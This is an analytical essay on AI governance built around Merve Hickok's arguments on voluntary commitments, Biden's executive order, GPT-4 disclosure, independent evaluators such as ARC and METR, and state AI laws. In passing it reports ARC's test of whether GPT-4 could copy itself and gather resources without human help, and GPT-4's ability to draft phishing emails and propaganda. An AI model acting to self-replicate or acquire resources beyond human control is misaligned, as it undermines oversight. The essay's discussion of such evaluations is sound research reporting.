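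The average score was 52%, according to the abstract of the paper by Wang and colleagues. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. Marking AI-generated content had the highest average, 92%, but half of the companies made no audio or image models and still received the points. Public reporting averaged 64%, research on societal risks 55% and information sharing 53%. Red-teaming and help with society's great challenges each averaged 35%, and reporting of flaws by outsiders averaged 34%.

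Security for model weights scored lowest, at 17%, with eleven companies at zero. (The body of the paper gives 22.9%, because Palantir is listed at 0% in one place and 100% in another.) The low score is weak evidence of broken promises. Companies have strong commercial reasons to guard their weights, since a thief could use a model without paying to develop it. They also have good reasons not to publish details of their security, and some of the signatories hardly develop models at all.

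A low score often means only that a company said little in public. Except under the public reporting commitment, the companies had not agreed to publish proof of what they did, and a company that shared its findings privately with the government might have been unable to disclose that.

The scores for public reporting are more revealing, because failing to publish a document can itself breach the pledge. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only five earned the point for publishing safety evaluations. Some of the others may not have released a major new model covered by the pledge, but the contrast is what one would expect from Hickok's argument about profit, since companies readily published the information that helps to sell a product.

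High scores also need some caution. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for any reasonable step because the commitment was too vague to support a stricter test.

Even a perfect score would not show that the pledges had changed anything, because there are no scores from before July 2023 for comparison and no similar group of companies that refused to sign. The researchers also searched for evidence from the beginning of 2023, so a company might have earned points for work it had started before signing. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better, in which case some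 companies may have promised what they were already doing.

The study therefore partly supports Hickok. It shows that the public cannot tell which companies have kept their promises when no one monitors compliance. This is also a problem for Castro and Omaar, because nobody can refine a measure without knowing whether it works. The evidence for Nonnecke's hopes is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave a federal institute access to their models for risk assessments, but no other company showed that it shared non-public information about risks with the government. The study did not examine who had influenced the wording of the pledges, so it did not test Hickok's complaint about corporate influence.

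### The executive order

Hickok was much more positive about Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023. She told VentureBeat, in *Biden AI exec order rolls out to applause, concerns of overreach*, that she hadn't expected such a broad order, "but we're happy to see it". She particularly liked the plan for rules on how federal agencies buy and use AI. CAIDP had been demanding that guidance from the Office of Management and Budget "for multiple years now", and in March she had asked Congress to press for it. She also approved of the administration's continued call for bipartisan legislation, and described the order as one part of its approach.

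Unlike the pledges, the order placed legal duties on companies. According to *Wired*'s *Joe Biden's Sweeping New Executive Order*, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel businesses to act for national security. Makers of large models had to tell the government when they were training a new one, how they protected it, and what their red-teaming had found. The same kind of testing had been voluntary in July. Even with the pledges in place, the White House had evidently moved toward the binding rules Scharre had called for. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, thought the order went too far and could hurt American competitiveness.

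The order had gaps that mattered for Hickok's concerns about rights. It applied to federal agencies, but state and local authorities ran much of the AI used in policing and criminal justice, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped the White House write its earlier AI Bill of Rights, told *Wired*. Federal agencies already had to publish yearly lists of the algorithms they used, and a Stanford Law School study had found that they did so inconsistently.

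A president can also cancel an executive order without asking Congress. A commentator in Just Security called this the order's largest weakness, since it lacked the strength and resilience of legislation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the voluntary commitments, so on paper the companies' promises lasted longer than the duties Hickok had welcomed. The kind of statute she had been asking for since March 2023 would have been harder to remove, because Congress would have had to vote to repeal it.

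## Transparency and independent evaluation of AI systems

Regulators who enforce a law and researchers who check a pledge both need to know what a company built and how. Hickok thought outsiders knew far too little about this. On the Carnegie Council podcast in July 2023, she put "the opaqueness of the business practices" first among her concerns about generative AI. She worried more about how companies developed and sold the systems than about the systems themselves.

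Hickok objected that companies did not disclose where their training data came from, how much of it there was, how they processed it, how they developed the model, or what safety precautions they took. She used GPT-4 as her example but said other products had the same problem. She argued that this secrecy kept researchers and regulators from properly understanding what companies were doing. Businesses that built products on such a model had no control over it and no part in governing it, but in her view they took on "all the downstream risks".

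She then turned to OpenAI's long list of forbidden uses. She appreciated that the company had acknowledged possible harms, but asked "how do you go about governing those risks". A rule against writing malicious code does not by itself prevent people from using a chatbot to write it.

This was a little unfair, because OpenAI had done more than publish a list. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reports that the company trained the model to refuse such requests, used reviewers and software to look for misuse, and banned some repeat offenders. It also reports that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content. But that figure came from OpenAI's own tests, and outsiders could not find out how much misuse got past the company's monitoring.

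### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) does not disclose the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. OpenAI wrote only that it had trained GPT-4 on publicly available and licensed data, then fine-tuned it using human feedback. It cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding the rest.

GPT-4 scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, but the researchers whom CAIDP cited in its complaint suspected that the model had seen some test questions in training. OpenAI had looked for exam questions in the training data, rerun each exam without the ones it found, and reported the lower of the two scores. It also disclosed that parts of a public benchmark called BIG-bench had accidentally got into the training data, and left out the BIG-bench result. These were sensible precautions,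 but nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the check without the training data.

The system card disclosed much more. In it, OpenAI covered 12 kinds of risk and printed harmful answers from an early version of GPT-4 beside the usually safer ones from the launch version. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a later paper on OpenAI's models, credits GPT-4 with setting a precedent for the industry, because OpenAI published test scores, safety disclosures and limitations together. That seems fair, though the industry also still says little about data.

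### How secrecy affects the harms she named

Hickok's case for disclosure is strongest on bias and privacy. She said that unrepresentative data was a known cause of bias and that generative AI magnified the problem. Outsiders can find biased answers by questioning a model, but without the data they can only guess at the cause. CAIDP made the same point in its complaint by quoting a warning from a paper on large language models that "undocumented training data perpetuates harm without recourse".

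OpenAI's bias testing also had a gap that mattered particularly to Hickok. The company focused on demeaning stereotypes rather than on decisions about who gets a loan or a job, and wrote that such uses needed careful testing across different groups. A bank that wanted to process loan applications with GPT-4 would have had to do that testing itself, knowing almost nothing about the training data, which illustrates the downstream risk Hickok described. The bank could still have tested the model on its own past applications.

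Hickok said that nobody knew what private, confidential or copyrighted material had gone into these systems. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's data might include publicly available personal information, and said it removed such information "where feasible". People could not tell from this whether OpenAI had used their own data. Hickok also said that companies trained on users' prompts unless the users opted out. OpenAI wrote that it used prompts "with consent from users", which is consistent with her account only if failing to opt out counts as consent.

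Secrecy about training data matters less for security and disinformation, because anyone with access to a model can check whether it will write malware or propaganda. OpenAI's outside testers found that GPT-4 could draft convincing phishing emails but was bad at building working exploits. With a human editor, it could rival human propagandists in many areas. Outsiders lacked information about how often people used it for these purposes.

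Hickok was "not comfortable with the word 'hallucination'" for false output and preferred "inaccuracy". She didn't explain why, and she had used "hallucinate" herself in the March open letter. OpenAI also used the word, though it acknowledged that the term might make the model seem human. "Inaccuracy" avoids that problem and fits her explanation that the system predicts a likely next word, which may not be true. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 did 19 percentage points better than its latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding false claims about the world in an internal evaluation. Outsiders could more easily check GPT-4's accuracy of about 60% on TruthfulQA, a public test.

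### Whether anyone independent tested GPT-4

In CAIDP's open letter, Hickok and Rotenberg wrote that an independent *impact* assessment before deployment "was never undertaken". In its complaint, CAIDP claimed more broadly that there had been no independent assessment at all. CAIDP's summary of the case did not mention OpenAI's outside testers.

OpenAI began recruiting those testers in August 2022 and eventually engaged more than 50 experts in fields including cybersecurity, chemistry, law and education. One group, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and found it ineffective at this.

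The letter's narrower claim holds up because OpenAI did not describe any independent impact assessment. Such an assessment considers what a product is for, whom it will affect and whether its benefits justify its risks, while red-teamers look for flaws.

Whether the complaint's broader claim was true depends on what "independent" means. When a company invites testers, it usually decides what they test, how much access they have, what they may publish, and, whatever they find, whether to release the product. Independent evaluators would make at least some of those decisions themselves. OpenAI chose the experts, the topics they tested, and the examples in the system card. It conceded that its selection of experts favored people with academic or industry backgrounds and ties to English-speaking, Western countries.

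ARC also had limited access. It did not test the final version, which was better at solving some problems, and could not fine-tune the versions it had. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to do both before anyone could reliably judge the released model.

None of the testers seems to have had the power to stop the release. OpenAI also recruited forecasters to predict how its launch plans would affect the race among AI companies. They said that waiting another six months would slow the race, but OpenAI did not wait. CAIDP was therefore wrong if it meant that no outsiders had tested GPT-4, but right if it meant that nobody free of OpenAI's control had assessed the released product.

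### Objections to her argument

Disclosure may achieve very little on its own. In *Transparency Won't Be Enough for AI Accountability*, Meehan (2023) pointed out that companies spend heavily on disclosures that often go unread, and that readers may lack the background to use them. Meehan, then a doctoral student in political science, wanted a funded government agency to arrange audits by independent researchers and to fine companies that broke the rules. Hickok would probably have agreed, since she wanted disclosure to be part of a system of enforceable law.

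Meehan also warned that disclosure rules can favor large firms, which can afford to comply and to lobby over the wording. This objection is more awkward for Hickok because she worries about corporate influence, but lawmakers can exempt small companies.

*AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) argues for planning a disclosure by first considering who will read it and what decisions it might inform. Hickok had named three audiences (researchers, regulators and business customers) but did not say what each needed. Regulators can demand confidential records, as the FTC did with OpenAI in 2023, so a company does not have to publish everything it discloses.

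Confidential disclosure would also address much of OpenAI's concern about competition and safety. Some details should stay secret, and OpenAI had good reason to hide the name of a dangerous chemical in its system card. A general description of the training data seems less likely to help anyone make a weapon, although it might help a rival or a copyright lawyer. OpenAI planned to give further technical details to outside advisers, who would help it decide what to publish. But this would have reduced the secrecy only if the advisers could disagree with the company in public.

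Researchers are also looking for ways to check a system without exposing its confidential details. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a claim without revealing the information behind it.

Evaluators also have not settled on their methods. In May 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an Anthropic risk report and criticized the company for relying on a staff survey, partly because of the survey's sample size and how its questions were framed. If experts can't agree on what counts as good evidence, a law that lets evaluators block a release might make the decision depend on an unreliable test. But this is no reason to keep evaluators out, since methods are unlikely to improve if only the developer can try them.

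### Disclosure and outside review in 2026

The most recent Foundation Model Transparency Index, from December 2025, scores AI companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. Fortune (2023) reported that GPT-4 earned 48 points in the first edition, in October 2023, when the average was 37 and the best score was 54.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, found that the average score had fallen to 40 from 58 a year earlier. OpenAI lost 14 points over that year. Among the six companies in all three editions, it fell from second place to fifth. The 13 companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, which was the problem with GPT-4's exam scores.

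The fall is partly due to tougher scoring. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators and tightened the criteria for several others. But some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 and then stopped.

The index measures disclosure, not safety, so IBM's score of 95 doesn't mean its models are harmless. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, and they may disclose more because business customers ask more questions than consumers do. If so, some of the companies Hickok worried about can get more information by choosing a different supplier.

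Outside evaluators now get much better access than ARC had, provided the company agrees. ARC's evaluation team later became METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff interviewed employees about fifteen times and examined internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

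Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see where the gaps are, but those who doubt the estimate cannot fully check it, much as outsiders could not fully check GPT-4's exam scores in 2023.

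METR criticized its host, Anthropic, in May, writing that the company's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it cited its expectations of future models rather than the performance of current ones.

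The main weakness is still that evaluations depend on the company's consent, so a company that expects a bad review can refuse one. Funding is another concern. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, disclosed in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. These were all unrestricted donations, and Transluce refuses any funding that would give a donor editorial control.

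State laws will make some disclosure and outside review compulsory:

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with annual revenue over $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.
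- Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require yearly independent audits of large developers. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The Illinois law comes closest to what Hickok wanted, because large developers will no longer be able to refuse an audit. But it requires a yearly audit, while CAIDP asked in 2023 for an assessment before each release. SB 53 is mainly about catastrophic harm, so a company could obey it without publishing anything about bias in lending.

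### What Hickok has said since 2025

In September 2025, Hickok gave a public lecture at the University of Michigan on whether and how governments should regulate AI. Her views on transparency are clearer in *AI governance is a function of trust*, an undated interview. It is probably from about the same time, since her title in it is also policy director at CAIDP.

Hickok made much the same complaint again, telling the interviewer, "Right now, we don't know what's in most models," and mentioning data, design decisions and safety thresholds. She said that even researchers were trying to figure out from the outside how the models worked, and that people inside the major companies could not be expected to have all the answers about evaluation and governance.

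She now put more emphasis on openness, calling for open data, transparent research and open-source infrastructure that laboratories around the world could build on. The index gives some reason for caution. Wan and colleagues found that DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which let others download their flagship models, averaged only 30 points. A developer can give away a model without revealing what went into it. The developer also can't easily monitor or withdraw copies running on other people's computers. Hickok did not discuss this risk in the interview.

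Hickok still thought existing law covered a good deal, including discrimination, product safety and deceptive practices. She wanted legislators to be "more surgical and precise" and to fill gaps such as deepfakes, human oversight and transparency requirements. She also complained that since 2023 the field had concentrated on large language models and neglected the older systems companies use for credit, hiring and housing decisions. The transparency index and the three state laws also focus on developers of large models, so they offer little to applicants rejected by those older systems.
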